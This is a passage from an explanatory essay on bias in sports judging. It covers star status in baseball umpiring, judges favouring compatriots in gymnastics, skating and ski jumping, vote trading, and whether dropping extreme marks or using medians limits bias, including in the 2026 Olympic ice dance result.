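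Measuring the dive itself would avoid the circularity. *Relationship between judges' scores and dive attributes from a video recording* (Luedeker and McGee, 2022) compared judges' scores with features measured from video, including the height of the dive, the diver's distance from the board on entry and the height of the splash. It reports that rankings based on the scores and on the measurements matched closely. A larger study could add the divers' past results and test whether, among dives with similar measurements, the better-known diver gets the higher mark. These measurements can't capture everything a judge should reward, so a researcher could also have new judges mark the same footage with the divers' names and faces hidden.

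### Star pitchers and the strike zone

When a baseball batter lets a pitch go by, the umpire must decide whether it passed through the strike zone, an imaginary box above home plate between roughly the batter's knees and chest. A pitch inside the zone is a strike, which helps the pitcher, and one outside it is a ball. Cameras in every major-league ballpark record where each pitch went, so the umpire's calls can be checked.

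Kim and King (2014), in *Seeing Stars*, compared the umpires' calls with the camera data for 756,848 pitches from the 2008 and 2009 seasons. Umpires got about 15% of them wrong. To measure status, Kim and King counted how many times each pitcher had made the All-Star Game, an annual exhibition match for which fans, players and managers select the leading players. Their model gives these error rates:

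| Umpire's mistake | Pitcher never an All-Star | Five-time All-Star |
|---|---|---|
| Calls a strike on a pitch outside the zone | 12.8% | 14.9% |
| Calls a ball on a pitch inside the zone | 18.9% | 17.2% |

Both differences favour the star. This might be because stars throw better pitches, or know which spots a particular umpire tends to misjudge, so Kim and King matched pitches in the same small zone, of the same type, with the same umpire and the same count of balls and strikes. All-Stars still had 6.7% higher odds of an undeserved strike and 5.7% lower odds of an undeserved ball. The effect was much larger for pitchers with five or more All-Star selections, and not clearly present for those with only one.

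The matching isn't perfect, because two pitches in the same zone can cross the plate at slightly different points. Some catchers are also good at making a pitch look like a strike by the way they catch it, but the star pitchers' advantage remained after Kim and King allowed for the catcher's skill.

The pattern looks more like expectation than deliberate favouritism. Umpires knew the league was using the cameras to check them, so they had good reason to avoid mistakes. Star status also brought more undeserved strikes to pitchers known for accuracy than to pitchers known for being wild. The classic example was Greg Maddux, an eight-time All-Star famous for his control. Bob Gibson, another All-Star pitcher, said umpires would give Maddux strikes on pitches several inches outside the zone because he was always around that spot.

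Kim and King also predicted that status would matter most for close calls, where the umpire is least sure. This held for pitches inside the strike zone, where stars had an advantage near the edge and none in the middle. For pitches outside the zone, closeness to the edge did not significantly change the stars' advantage.

*Searching for Judgment Biases Among Elite Basketball Referees* found no significant effect of reputation in 250 incidents where the referee could have called a foul on the attacking player. Referees called one in 15.4% of cases when the attacker had a much stronger reputation, and in 19.9% when the players' reputations were similar. But only 39 incidents involved an attacker with a much stronger reputation, so the study could easily have missed an effect as small as the one in baseball.

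### Is it a mistake to use an athlete's record?

A judge might reasonably treat past results as evidence. If the judge only half saw a landing, and the gymnast lands cleanly nine times out of ten, the judge can sensibly guess that the landing was probably clean. So perhaps some reputation bias makes marks more accurate.

For a judge working alone, it can. Suppose a gymnast's routines are worth 9.0 on average and vary from day to day with a standard deviation of 0.3. A judge who ignores the gymnast's record makes errors that also have a standard deviation of 0.3. The record and the judge's eyes are then equally reliable guides to today's routine, and the most accurate mark is halfway between them:

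mark = ½ × the gymnast's usual quality + ½ × the quality the judge saw

This reduces the judge's typical error from 0.30 to 0.21 points.

But suppose the gymnast has a bad day and performs a routine worth 8.2. A judge who sees it accurately and then applies the formula gives it 8.6. Then a newcomer whose routines are usually worth 8.2 has a good day and performs one worth 8.4, for which the formula gives 8.3. The star wins by 0.3 points after performing 0.2 points worse. Using the record makes marks more accurate on average by pulling them towards each performer's usual level, but this also hides the upsets that a competition is supposed to allow.

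The case for using the record gets weaker still when there is a panel. Averaging reduces the judges' separate errors, but if they all lean towards the same record, it does nothing about the lean. With the numbers above, and judges whose errors are independent, the typical error of the panel's average is:

| Judges | Ignoring the record | Using the record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
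| 9 | 0.10 | 0.16 |

With more than three judges, the panel does better if everyone ignores the record. The threshold of three depends on assumed inputs, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. If the judges shared a bad view, for example, the panel would have to be larger before ignoring the record helped.

A federation with nine judges could still make its scores slightly more accurate by having the judges ignore a performer's past results, then adding those results once at the end with a weight of about 10%. No sport would do this openly, because it would mean giving the champion extra points for last year's results, but judges who rely on reputation do the same thing less visibly.

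The argument for using a performer's record is stronger when one person judges alone, as an umpire or a lone checker of an AI agent's work does, because there are no colleagues' judgments to average. Even so, using the record doesn't seem to help in baseball. About two thirds of the pitches that Kim and King analysed were outside the strike zone. With that mix, the error rates they found imply that umpires misjudge about 14.8% of pitches by someone who has never been an All-Star and 15.7% by a five-time All-Star. Favouring the star would reduce mistakes only if more than about 55% of the star's pitches that batters let go by were in the strike zone. This calculation is rough because stars may throw a different mix, but their mix would have to differ a lot from other pitchers' to change the conclusion.

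In skating, judges who let earlier results influence their marks also count those results twice. A skater who leads by four points after the opening programme keeps those points in the final total. If the judges give her an extra point in the free skate because they remember her lead, she has in effect started the free skate five points ahead.

A rule against using reputation would be justified even if using it made marks more accurate on average, because the medal is for the performance on the day and a newcomer can't do anything about having no record. Mistakes in a star's favour can also improve the star's record. Kim and King estimate that one undeserved strike raises the chance that the pitcher's team will win by about 0.3 percentage points. Enough such strikes could help a pitcher earn another All-Star selection, which would make umpires a little more generous the following season.

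## How much do judges favour athletes from their own country?

In most sports researchers have studied, judges mark their compatriots slightly higher than the rest of the panel does. The difference is usually between an eighth and a half of the spread in judges' marks for the same performance. National bias is easier to measure than reputation bias because judges from other countries provide a comparison. Researchers know much less about why judges favour compatriots.

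### Separating favouritism from generosity

Suppose a Polish judge gives a Polish ski jumper 18.5 points for style, and the other four judges average 18.0. The extra half point may be national bias, or the judge may be generous to everyone. The judge's marks for jumpers from other countries help distinguish the two. If those marks average 0.3 points above the other judges' marks, 0.3 of the half point is ordinary leniency and the remaining 0.2 is the estimate of national bias.

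One jump proves very little, so researchers estimate the bias from thousands of marks at once, using a regression. Braeunig (2025), in *Patriotic bias in sports judging*, uses a simpler model than Heiniger and Mercier did for gymnastics, with no term for rivals:

mark = performance + judge's leniency + β × same country + error

In symbols, for judge j and performance p:

S_jp = Q_p + L_j + β·N_jp + e_jp

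Q_p is everything that raises or lowers the whole panel's marks for a performance, including its quality. L_j is judge j's leniency, which is negative for a strict judge. N_jp is 1 if the judge and the athlete come from the same country and 0 otherwise, so β is the average number of points judges add for a compatriot. The Polish judge marks a compatriot 0.5 above the panel and everyone else 0.3 above it, so 0.5 = 0.3 + β, and β is 0.2.

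An analysis that ignores differences in judges' leniency can find national bias where there is none. For example, two judges might treat all countries alike, but one always marks 0.3 points above the panel and the other 0.3 below. The lenient judge comes from a country with many athletes and marks 30 compatriots, while the strict judge marks only 10. The average compatriot then gets (30 × 0.3 − 10 × 0.3) ÷ 40 = 0.15 extra points, which looks like national bias. If the strict judge came from the country with more athletes instead, the same calculation would give −0.15, an error that could hide a real bias.

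*National bias in international sports judging* (Braeunig, 2025) reviews 34 studies that tested whether judges favour compatriots. Half of the studies did not correct for some judges being more lenient than others.

Even with this correction, β would be the same whether the Polish judge favoured the jumper or was the only judge to notice how good the jump was. The method also doesn't adjust the other judges' marks, although those judges may have reacted to having a Polish judge on the panel.

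### From trampoline to ski jumping

Braeunig's review covers 68 contributions. Of these, 37 analyse judges' marks, and the rest are mostly theoretical. Of the 34 studies on whether judges favour compatriots, 28 found the bias or at least signs of it, while eight found none in at least one sport. A few studies covered several sports and are counted in both groups. The 12 studies that Braeunig considers strongest all found some bias. They include Zitzewitz (2006) on skating and ski jumping, Emerson and colleagues (2009) on diving at the 2000 Olympics, and Sandberg (2018) on dressage.

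Where these studies allow a comparison, the bias is 13% to 50% of the spread in judges' scores for the same performance. The spread on Alysa Liu's flying camel spin was about one grade, so a judge from her own country, as one of the nine on the panel, would add 0.13 to 0.5 of a grade to their score.

Gymnastics gives the clearest picture of how much the bias varies within one federation. Heiniger and Mercier expressed it as a share of the normal judging error for a routine of the same quality:

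| Discipline | All gymnasts | Top eight finalists |
|---|---|---|
| Men's artistic | 43% | 68% |
| Rhythmic | 34% | 30% (not significant) |
| Women's artistic | 28% | 55% |
| Aerobic | 25% | 50% |
| Acrobatic | 4% (not significant) | 8% (not significant) |
| Trampoline | −5% (not significant) | 2% (not significant) |

The null results for acrobatic gymnastics and trampoline each rest on more than 250 marks that judges gave to compatriots, which is enough data to make a bias above about 16% unlikely in either discipline. Most of the other null results, which come from skating, dressage, and artistic and rhythmic gymnastics, are weaker because the researchers did not correct for leniency.

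Averages also hide large differences between judges. In men's artistic gymnastics, some active judges had a bias about twice the normal judging error. The average bias was 71% of that error for South Korean judges and −12% for Dutch judges, but Heiniger and Mercier note that one extreme South Korean judge may account for part of the gap. A country's place in a ranking of bias can therefore depend on a few judges.

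To see whether the bias affected results, they recalculated the all-around finals, in which gymnasts compete on every apparatus, without the marks from compatriot judges. The ranking changed in 42% of these finals, and the medal places changed in one. But removing any judge's marks will sometimes swap two gymnasts who are a few hundredths of a point apart. A fairer test would compare the 42% with how often the ranking changes when a randomly chosen judge's marks are removed.

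In ski jumping, equipment measures distance and five judges mark style. Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski analysed 76,775 marks from 203 competitions in a 2022 study. According to Science Norway's *Ski jumping judges favour contestants from their own nations*, Russian judges gave compatriots 0.22 points more than the other judges did, which is almost three quarters of the 0.3-point spread between marks for the same performance. French, Czech and Polish judges also favoured compatriots, but Norwegian and Finnish judges did not.

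In *Nationalistic bias in sport performance evaluations*, Lyngstad, Härkönen and Rønneberg (2020) also found national bias in ski jumping but concluded that it was too small to matter much for results. The bias had not changed markedly between the 2006–2008 and 2015–2016 seasons. Their conclusion is probably right for most jumps, but even a small bias could affect the result of a very close competition, such as the 2020 ski flying world championship, which Halvor Egner Granerud of Norway lost by 0.5 points.

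Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2026) report in *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism* that freeski halfpipe judges also favoured athletes from their own country, but that this bias mostly became insignificant after the sport changed how it combines marks.

### The 2026 Winter Olympics

Lev Akabas of the sports business publication Sportico analysed the figure skating marks from Milan. The American radio station KFGO reports that judges' total marks for their compatriots were 1.93 points higher than their colleagues' in the short programme and 3.34 points higher in the long one. In the short programmes, 30 of 36 judges favoured skaters from their own country.

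Sauertieg reports in *Data Shows Clear Bias In Figure Skating Scoring At Winter Olympics* that, across all the skating events, 49 of the 59 judges who marked a compatriot were more generous to compatriots than to other skaters. If each judge had been equally likely to lean either way, the chance of at least 49 leaning towards compatriots would be less than one in a million. In ice dance, where a French pair's narrow and disputed win drew attention to the French judge, 14 of the 15 teams with a compatriot on the panel got an above-average score from that compatriot.

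Judges marked a compatriot's programme 100 times. They gave it the highest total on the panel 27 times and the lowest twice. With nine judges and no bias, each should happen about 11 times. General leniency is a poor explanation, because strict judges should have given the lowest total about as often as lenient judges gave the highest.

The bias had a much smaller effect on the final scores. An extra 3.34 points from one of nine judges is about 2% of Liu's free skate score, and would add 0.37 points in a plain average. Liu led Kaori Sakamoto by 2.53 points in that programme. The bias also helps a skater only against rivals who have no compatriot on the panel, or a less generous one.

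Skating judges have shown a similar bias for years. BuzzFeed News' *The Edge* analysed more than 1,600 performances from the 2016–17 season until December 2017 and found an average advantage of 3.4 points for skaters from a judge's own country. The scoring rules and mix of events differed, so the two figures are only roughly comparable. After the 2018 Olympics, BuzzFeed News' *How Figure Skating Judges May Have Shaped The Olympic Podium* (2018) identified at least two cases where national preference may have changed the final standings, including a gold medal.

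### Do judges do it on purpose?

Some judges have probably favoured compatriots deliberately. The former skating champion Katarina Witt said of judges under state-controlled sports systems, "They were told to. They had no choice." But judges may also favour compatriots because they learned the same style of skating, know the athletes personally, or have seen them more often.

It is not obvious that judges try harder to help athletes from their own country when a medal is at stake, as we would expect if they planned the bias. In the gymnastics table, the bias in men's artistic gymnastics rises from 43% of the normal error to 68% among the best finalists, and Heiniger and Mercier conclude that judges "bend the rules further when it counts". However, the normal error shrinks as routines get better, so the finalists' bonus is smaller in points. A finalist whose routine is worth 9.5 gains about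 0.06 points (0.68 × 0.09), while a routine worth 8.5 gains about 0.09 at the average rate of bias (0.43 × 0.20). The finalist's bonus is still more likely to decide a medal.

Studies disagree about whether judges are more biased when the stakes are higher. In *Nationalism in Winter Sports Judging and Its Lessons for Organizational Decision Making*, Zitzewitz (2006) found that judges appear to adjust their bias strategically, depending on the stakes and on how closely others are watching. Braeunig lists seven studies that found no evidence of a larger bias when the stakes were higher. Many researchers who discuss strategic bias compared two estimates without testing whether the difference could be due to chance.

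A judge who wanted a compatriot to win could also mark down the compatriot's rivals, but this seems to be rare. In their 2021 journal article, Heiniger and Mercier found it in women's artistic and rhythmic gymnastics, but the effect was only 5% to 7% of the within-performance spread. Sandberg found none in dressage. But researchers usually define rivals as the athletes who finish next to the compatriot in the ranking, and a judge can't know in advance who they will be.

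Surfing avoids that difficulty because surfers compete in head-to-head heats, so the rival is obvious. Sampaio (2012) found that judges marked down a compatriot's rival substantially when the compatriot was in danger of losing, and less when the compatriot was already ahead. This looks deliberate, but the study did not correct for leniency.

Career pressure could make judges favour compatriots even if they would prefer to be fair. *How ski jumping gets Olympic judging right* (Zitzewitz, 2014) reports that skating judges were more biased at lesser competitions than at major ones, while the opposite was true of ski jumping judges. National federations choose skating judges and the international federation chooses ski jumping judges, so both groups seem to behave in the way that is more likely to get them to the Olympics. Patriotism alone would not explain why the pattern reverses between the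 sports.

A much more innocent habit could also produce a measurable bias. Campbell and Galbraith (1996) suggested that judges who can't decide between two neighbouring marks give a compatriot the higher one and everyone else either one. If a judge is undecided between 8.25 and 8.50, a compatriot always gets 8.50 while other athletes average 8.375, so the compatriot gains half a step on the scale.

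Rounding up for compatriots fits the size of the bias at the 2022 Winter Olympics surprisingly well. According to Braeunig, skating judges there gave compatriots an extra 0.11 points on each programme mark, where half a step was 0.125, and an extra 0.27 of a grade on individual elements, where half a step was 0.5. Rounding up could explain both figures if judges were torn between two marks about half the time on elements and nine times in ten on programme marks. Nine in ten sounds high, but a quarter of a point is a fine distinction for something like interpretation. Rounding up can't explain the gymnastics judges whose bias is twice the normal error.

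### Shared training, familiarity and snowboarding

Judges also favour people from their own circle when nationality is not involved. Litman and Stratmann (2018) found that skating judges at regional and national competitions favoured athletes from their own local clubs. Friendship, familiarity or a shared idea of good skating could explain this.

Evidence from the Cold War is mixed on whether politics or a shared skating culture influenced judges more. East and West German judges gave similar marks despite belonging to opposing blocs, which suggests that shared culture mattered more, but Braeunig considers the statistics behind that finding seriously flawed. Sala and colleagues (2007) studied skating competitions from 1948 to 2002 and found bias between NATO and Warsaw Pact countries that diminished after the Cold War. This suggests that politics contributed to the bias, because a shared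 sense of style is unlikely to have changed that quickly.

Ste-Marie found that judges can come to prefer a performance after seeing it repeatedly, but expected familiarity alone to have only a small effect in real competitions, because judges may correct for it when they remember the athlete. They presumably do remember compatriots they have watched for years.

Attitudes to rules may also affect how much judges favour compatriots. In ski jumping, the bias is stronger among judges from countries that score worse on an international index of perceived corruption. Science Norway suggests that this reflects how acceptable people find it to break rules for their own benefit, rather than bribery. But gymnastics does not show the same correlation, and Sandberg found no link between dressage judges' bias and measures of nationalism in their countries.

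The most direct test of whether shared training increases bias compares skating with snowboarding. Skaters and their judges start in local clubs and rise through the same national federations, while snowboarders spend much of the year abroad and belong to a more international community. Braeunig therefore predicted that skating judges would be more biased, and compared 46 of them with eight snowboarding judges at the 2022 Olympics. The bias was 0.12 standard deviations in skating and 0.01 in snowboarding.

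Much of this ninefold difference comes from how Braeunig measured bias. He divided it by the standard deviation of all the marks in each sport, across good and bad performances. In snowboarding the standard deviation was 27.9 points out of 100, partly because a fall ruins a run, so an average bonus of 0.36 points looks tiny.

The bonus looks larger when compared with how much judges disagree about the same run. In freeski halfpipe, which uses the same 100-point scale, Krumer and colleagues report that two judges' marks for one run differ by an average of 2.4 points, which corresponds to a spread of roughly 2 points in the marks for a single run. If snowboarding judges disagree about as much, their bias is around a sixth of that spread, which is at the low end of the range for other sports but not negligible. Skating judges may well be more biased than snowboarding judges, but probably not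 nine times as biased.

Skating and snowboarding also differ in ways unrelated to training. Skating judges have a much more complicated task, and their national federations nominate them. Either could explain some of the difference in bias. Time pressure is an unlikely explanation, because skating judges grade elements within seconds and give programme marks afterwards, yet the standardised bias is almost the same for both types of mark. Subjectivity doesn't explain the difference either, since snowboarding has looser criteria but a smaller bias.

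### How the rest of the panel reacts

A compatriot judge may also affect the other judges' marks. If they expect favouritism, they can offset it by marking the athlete down, or reinforce it by marking the athlete up. They might reinforce it as part of a vote-trading deal, in which judges agree to favour each other's athletes in the same event or across several events.

These reactions can matter more than the original bias. If the compatriot on a ski jumping panel adds 0.20 points and each of the other four judges takes off 0.05, the jumper gains nothing overall. But the compatriot's mark is 0.25 above the others, so the regression overstates the bias. If the compatriot on a skating panel adds 0.20 and each of the other eight judges adds 0.05, the regression shows a gap of only 0.15. Yet the nine marks together have risen by 0.60 points, two thirds of it from judges with no national tie to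 the skater.

Researchers measure how other judges respond to a compatriot's favouritism by comparing their marks for an athlete when a compatriot is on the panel with their marks when none is. Zitzewitz found that in ski jumping, the other judges lowered their marks enough to offset the favouritism almost exactly. In skating, they raised their marks too, and most of a skater's benefit from having a compatriot on the panel came from them.

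Reinforcement doesn't prove that anyone made a deal. Dressage judges also give higher marks to riders who have a compatriot elsewhere on the panel, and Sandberg suggests that they may be reluctant to stand out or may feel some loyalty to their fellow judges. The stronger evidence for vote trading is that skaters benefited even when their compatriots were judging other events, which a deal across events can explain but a wish to agree with others on the same panel can't.

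Braeunig is more sceptical about how much vote trading matters. Braeunig's review reports that the total effect of having a compatriot on a skating panel, from favouritism and vote trading together, was 13.7% of the within-performance spread under the newer scoring system and 17.8% under the old one. Braeunig argues that vote trading can't add much, because these figures are near the bottom of the usual range for favouritism alone.

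That comparison is probably misleading. In the newer system's early years, the public could not see which judge had given which mark, so Zitzewitz could only estimate the effect on the panel as a whole, whereas the usual range is for a single judge. If one judge in nine favours a compatriot by 50% of the spread, the panel's average rises by less than 6% of the spread, so a 14% rise would require other judges to raise their marks too.

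Later research on ski jumping disagrees with Zitzewitz. *Ski Jumping Judging Bias* (2022) reports that Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2022) found no significant difference in the marks other judges gave to jumpers who had a compatriot on the panel. Bouwens and colleagues (2022) found reinforcement, the opposite of Zitzewitz's result, but it was significant only at events without spectators.

One reason may be home advantage. Athletes often perform better at home, and if home events are also more likely to have a home judge, the other judges will seem generous when they are only marking better jumps. According to Braeunig, the 2022 study argues that other judges' apparent reactions become much less significant after adjusting for home advantage. This could explain the reinforcement that Bouwens and colleagues found. It is a less natural explanation for the offsetting that Zitzewitz found, because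 unadjusted home advantage should make offsetting harder to see.

The studies also cover different seasons, so judges' habits may have changed between them. Or the original estimate may have been partly chance, since the effect Zitzewitz found was small for each judge. Analysing all the seasons with the same adjustment for home advantage would help to show which explanation is right.

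## What does dropping the highest and lowest marks achieve?

Dropping the highest and lowest marks limits how much one judge's wildly wrong mark can distort the score. It does little about small biases, which are the most common, and nothing about errors that the whole panel shares. It may also discourage judges from favouring compatriots. A study of freeskiing supports this, but its evidence is weaker than it looks.

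### Five marks and three averages

Suppose five honest judges give a routine 7.9, 8.0, 8.0, 8.0 and 8.1. Their plain average, or mean, is 8.0. So is the trimmed mean, which here averages the middle three marks, and so is the median, the single mark that remains if you keep trimming from both ends. But the three react differently when judges change their marks:

| What the judges do | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
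|---|---|---|---|
| All mark honestly | 8.00 | 8.00 | 8.0 |
| One raises an 8.0 to 8.1 | 8.02 | 8.03 | 8.0 |
| One raises an 8.0 to 9.0 | 8.20 | 8.03 | 8.0 |
| Two raise an 8.0 to 9.0 | 8.40 | 8.37 | 8.1 |
| All add 0.5 | 8.50 | 8.50 | 8.5 |

When one judge gives 9.0, the trimmed mean rises much less than the mean, but it still rises. The rule drops only one high mark, which is now the 9.0 instead of the 8.1, so the 8.1 counts. A 10.0 would have raised the trimmed mean by the same amount, so the judge gains nothing by exaggerating further.

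In the second row, a judge who adds only a tenth of a point changes the trimmed mean more than the plain mean, because a mark that isn't dropped counts for a third of the score instead of a fifth.

National bias is usually between an eighth and a half of the within-performance spread, so a biased mark often doesn't stand out. If all five judges are equally likely to give an extreme mark, each judge's mark survives trimming three times in five and then counts for a third of the score. On average, a small bias therefore adds 3/5 × 1/3 = 1/5 of its size to the score, as in a plain mean. Even when the bias is half the spread, trimming removes only about 2% of its effect if judges' errors are normally distributed. But trimming does limit the effect of a huge bias. However large one judge's bias is, it raises the trimmed mean of five marks by only about a third of the spread on average.

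That protection mostly disappears when two judges lean the same way, because the rule drops only one of their marks. It disappears completely when all the judges lean the same way. As the last row of the table shows, adding half a point to every mark raises the score by half a point, whichever average the federation uses.

### Would a median keep judges honest?

A scoring rule can also affect the marks judges give. Suppose one of five judges thinks a gymnast should score 8.3, and the other four give 7.9, 8.0, 8.0 and 8.1. If the federation uses the plain mean, an honest 8.3 produces a score of only 8.06. To raise the score to 8.3, the judge has to give 9.5.

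A judge can't raise the median by exaggerating a mark that is already above it, and moving that mark below the median could only lower it.

The economist Hervé Moulin proved a general version of this in 1980. He assumed that preferences are single-peaked, meaning each voter has one ideal outcome and likes other outcomes less the further they are from it in either direction. If the median vote decides, no voter can do better than to vote for their ideal, however the others vote.

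Moulin's theorem gives sport only limited reassurance, because it implies that judges will vote for the result they want, which may not be the one the athlete deserves. Under a median rule, a judge who wants a compatriot to score as high as possible has no reason to give less than 10. Krumer and colleagues add that most real preferences have several dimensions and that real decisions rarely follow the median. If a judge cares mainly about who wins, for example, the ideal score for one athlete depends on the scores of the others. Krumer and colleagues also cite David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks, who showed in 1996 that sincere voting can be irrational even when everybody wants to choose the best option.

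The theory is less clear about trimmed means, which most judged sports use. The International Organization of Securities Commissions, a body of financial regulators, recommends them because they "reduce the individual incentive to try to manipulate". Judges who want to look fair have a reason to keep their marks close to the others, so that their marks count. But as the table shows, a judge who wants to help an athlete should still give the highest mark on the panel, because when that mark is dropped, the next highest is kept. We can't tell from theory alone which motive is stronger.

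Two laboratory experiments tested this with people dividing a budget between public projects. Clemens Puppe and Jana Rollmann (2021) found that participants were significantly more likely to vote sincerely under a median rule than under a mean rule. Philippos Louis and colleagues (2023) varied the amount of trimming and found that participants always misreported their preferences to some extent, but did so less as trimming increased.

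In both experiments, participants had different ideal budgets by design, whereas judges are supposed to apply the same standard to the same performance. Participants were also making an unfamiliar decision for small payments, with no career to protect. So the experiments support the idea that trimming discourages exaggeration, but they don't show how much it would change an experienced judge's marks.

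### The freeski halfpipe

Freeski halfpipe comes closer to a real test because the sport changed its rule. Skiers perform tricks down a U-shaped channel of snow, and each judge scores the whole run from 0 to 100. Until the 2018/19 season, five judges marked each run and all their marks counted. Since then, six judges have usually marked each run, occasionally seven, and the highest and lowest marks don't count. The results sheets cross out the dropped marks, so anyone can see which judges gave them.

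Krumer and colleagues analysed 29,383 marks for 5,305 runs at World Cups, World Championships and Olympic Games between the 2012/13 and 2023/24 seasons. They compared each compatriot judge with the other judges of the same run, and adjusted for how lenient each judge was in each season. Judges favoured compatriots by these amounts:

| Competitions | Without trimming | With trimming |
|---|---|---|
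| All | 0.365 points | 0.125 points |
| Men's qualifying | 0.214 | 0.136 |
| Men's finals | 0.635 | 0.105 |
| Women's qualifying | 0.387 | −0.016 |
| Women's finals | 0.477 | 0.468 |

The overall bias fell by two thirds. This was measured on the judges' marks before the computer dropped any, so the fall came from a change in how the judges marked and not just from dropping marks.

The ranking of the marks shows a similar pattern. Without bias, a compatriot on a panel of five should give the highest mark 20% of the time, but these judges did so about 28% of the time. On a panel of six, the unbiased share is 16.7%, and after the change compatriots gave the highest mark 19.4% of the time in men's competitions and 21.2% in women's.

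Krumer and colleagues conclude that trimming was the main reason for the fall. There are several grounds for doubt.

The fall could be due to chance. The estimate is 0.240 points, with a standard error of 0.168, so the data are compatible with a fall of up to about 0.57 points or a rise of up to about 0.09. The bias was statistically significant before the change and not afterwards, but this doesn't mean that the two periods differ significantly. The fall in men's finals is significant on its own, but it is one of eleven overlapping comparisons, and women's finals, where the stakes are also high, show almost no fall.

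The panels grew at the same time, but the extra judge is a poor explanation for a fall of two thirds in the measured bias. Krumer and colleagues show that if the original five judges kept marking as before, adding a sixth could reduce the measured bias by at most 20%, which would happen if the sixth always agreed with the compatriot. A sixth judge who marked like the other four wouldn't change the bias at all.

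A change in who was judging is harder to dismiss. Of the 55 judges in the data, 29 worked before the rule change and 38 after it, so only 12 worked in both periods. The newer judges may have been less biased to begin with. Adjusting for leniency doesn't solve this, because a judge can be strict with everyone and still favour compatriots. Following only those 12 judges would better test whether trimming changed anyone's behaviour, though 12 people might not provide enough data.

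Soon after the rule changed, the sport also introduced an automatic alert for extreme gaps between judges' marks. The alert probably mattered less than the rule change, because an extra third of a point for a compatriot is small compared with the usual gap between two judges and would rarely trigger it. Krumer and colleagues found that the spread of marks didn't shrink after the alert was introduced.

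The study's biggest gap is that it has no comparison group. All the panels in the data switched to trimming together, so anything else that changed judges' habits around 2018 would look like an effect of trimming. Snowboard halfpipe, which has always used trimming, would be a natural comparison. If its judges also became less biased over those years, trimming probably didn't cause the fall in bias in freeskiing.

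Trimming probably reduced the bias somewhat, since the estimate is in the same direction as the laboratory results and judges can see their marks crossed out in public. But the size of the reduction is very uncertain. The bias also had little effect on scores to begin with. An extra 0.365 points from one of five judges raises a run's score by only 0.07 out of 100.

### The 2026 Olympic ice dance final

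A much larger bias can get through trimming if a judge spreads it across many small marks. This may have happened in ice dance at the 2026 Winter Olympics. Laurence Fournier Beaudry and Guillaume Cizeron of France won with 225.82 points across the rhythm dance and free dance, against 224.39 for Madison Chock and Evan Bates of the United States, according to Reuters' *Olympics-Figure skating-ISU stands by ice dance scoring amid Olympic fan backlash* (2026).

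The overall margin was 1.43 points. In the free dance alone, the French judge's marks put the French couple 7.71 points ahead, by far the widest gap among the nine judges, according to Newser's *Figure Skating Has a Judging Controversy* (2026).

The ISU lists the free dance judges by number, and only judge 1's marks add up to that gap. Judge 1 gave each couple nine element grades and three programme marks, or 24 marks across the two couples. Skating drops the highest and lowest marks for each of these items separately.

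Only one of judge 1's 24 marks was the sole highest or lowest on the panel, a 9.50 for the Americans' presentation. For each of the others, at least one other judge gave the same mark or a more extreme one. For the Americans' choreographic steps, for example, judge 1 and one other judge gave a 4 and the other seven gave a 5, so the computer dropped one 4 and kept the other. Judge 1's marks were rarely far from the rest of the panel's, but small differences in the same direction added up to nearly eight points.

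Trimming made this judge slightly more influential. Judge 1's marks improved the French couple's position in the free dance by about 1.1 points with trimming, compared with about 0.9 if all nine judges' marks had simply been averaged. As in the five-judge example, this is because a mark that isn't dropped counts for more of the average, here a seventh instead of a ninth.

Newsday (2026) reports that Chock and Bates would have won without the French judge's score. That is true only if we remove the judge from both dances. The ISU doesn't name the judges in the rhythm dance either, but one of them favoured the French couple by much more than the others did, and was presumably the same person. Recalculating the total from the published marks gives these results:

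| How the marks are combined | Winner and margin |
|---|---|
| Official method | French couple by 1.43 |
| Official method, without the French judge in the free dance | French couple by about 0.4 |
| Official method, without the French judge in either dance | Americans by about 0.5 |
| Plain average of all nine judges | French couple by about 1.0 |
| Median of the nine marks for each item | Americans by about 1.3 |

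The last row doesn't show that the Americans deserved to win, because a median can be very sensitive to a judge in the middle when the scale is coarse, even though an extreme judge can hardly move it. Grades for elements are whole numbers, so if five judges give a 5 and four give a 4, the median is 5, but it would drop to 4 if one of the five gave a 4 instead. This event had several such splits.

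The ISU said it had "full confidence in the scores given" and that some range of scores is normal. As safeguards, it cited dropping the highest and lowest marks, the technical panel's checks, the judges' regular training and a committee that assesses officials.

The marks support part of this defence. Four judges preferred the French couple's free dance and four preferred the Americans', while the ninth had them level to within a few hundredths of a point. Another judge gave the French couple a higher total than the French judge did. The judge who most favoured the Americans put them ahead by about four points, and removing that judge's marks would increase the French lead. When a result is this close, the winner can depend on which judge we remove, and choosing whom to remove after the event can't tell us who skated better.

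Justin Peters of the magazine Slate came to a similar view, according to Newser. He thought the scores were too close to blame the result on bias, and noted that the American, Italian, Spanish and Canadian judges also gave their own skaters notably high scores. The French judge may simply have preferred the French couple's skating, as other judges did.

But the ISU's argument about dropping extreme marks doesn't fit this case, because the rule hardly affected the marks people complained about. The technical panel couldn't have corrected them either, since it doesn't mark quality. Dropping the highest and lowest totals for each couple, much as gymnastics does, would have helped a little. The French judge's total for the Americans was the panel's lowest, so it would have been dropped, and the French couple's free dance margin would have shrunk from 0.97 to about 0.6.

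### The cost of throwing marks away

Most of the marks that trimming removes are honest. Zitzewitz concluded in 2006 that ski jumping, and especially figure skating, trimmed too many marks and so discarded useful information.

The loss is smaller than it sounds if the rule drops only one mark from each end. If five judges make independent, normally distributed errors, the trimmed mean of their three middle marks is about as precise as the plain mean of 4.4 judges, because the dropped marks still help determine which marks are in the middle. The median of five is about as precise as the mean of 3.5 judges. These figures assume that the judges are equally reliable, which isn't true when only one of them can see a fault, as in the dressage example.

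Zitzewitz also suggested that heavy trimming may make it easier for judges to trade votes. The five-judge example shows how this could happen, because trimming limits what a judge can do alone but gives that judge a good reason to find a partner. A judge who gives 9.0 instead of 8.0 raises the trimmed mean by only 0.03, but if a second judge joins in, the total gain is 0.37. With a plain mean, each judge would add 0.20 with or without a partner.

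As another remedy, Peters suggested that judges stand aside when skaters from their own country compete. This would remove a compatriot's mark whether or not it was the highest or lowest. But skaters would then face different panels, and some judges are stricter than others. Suppose eight judges give a programme 130 points on average and a ninth, who is strict with everybody, gives it 128. The average is 129.8 with the strict judge and 130 without, so a skater from the strict judge's country would gain 0.2 points just because that judge stood aside. To make this fair, a federation would need to adjust for each judge's usual strictness.

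### Counting rounds before judges in boxing

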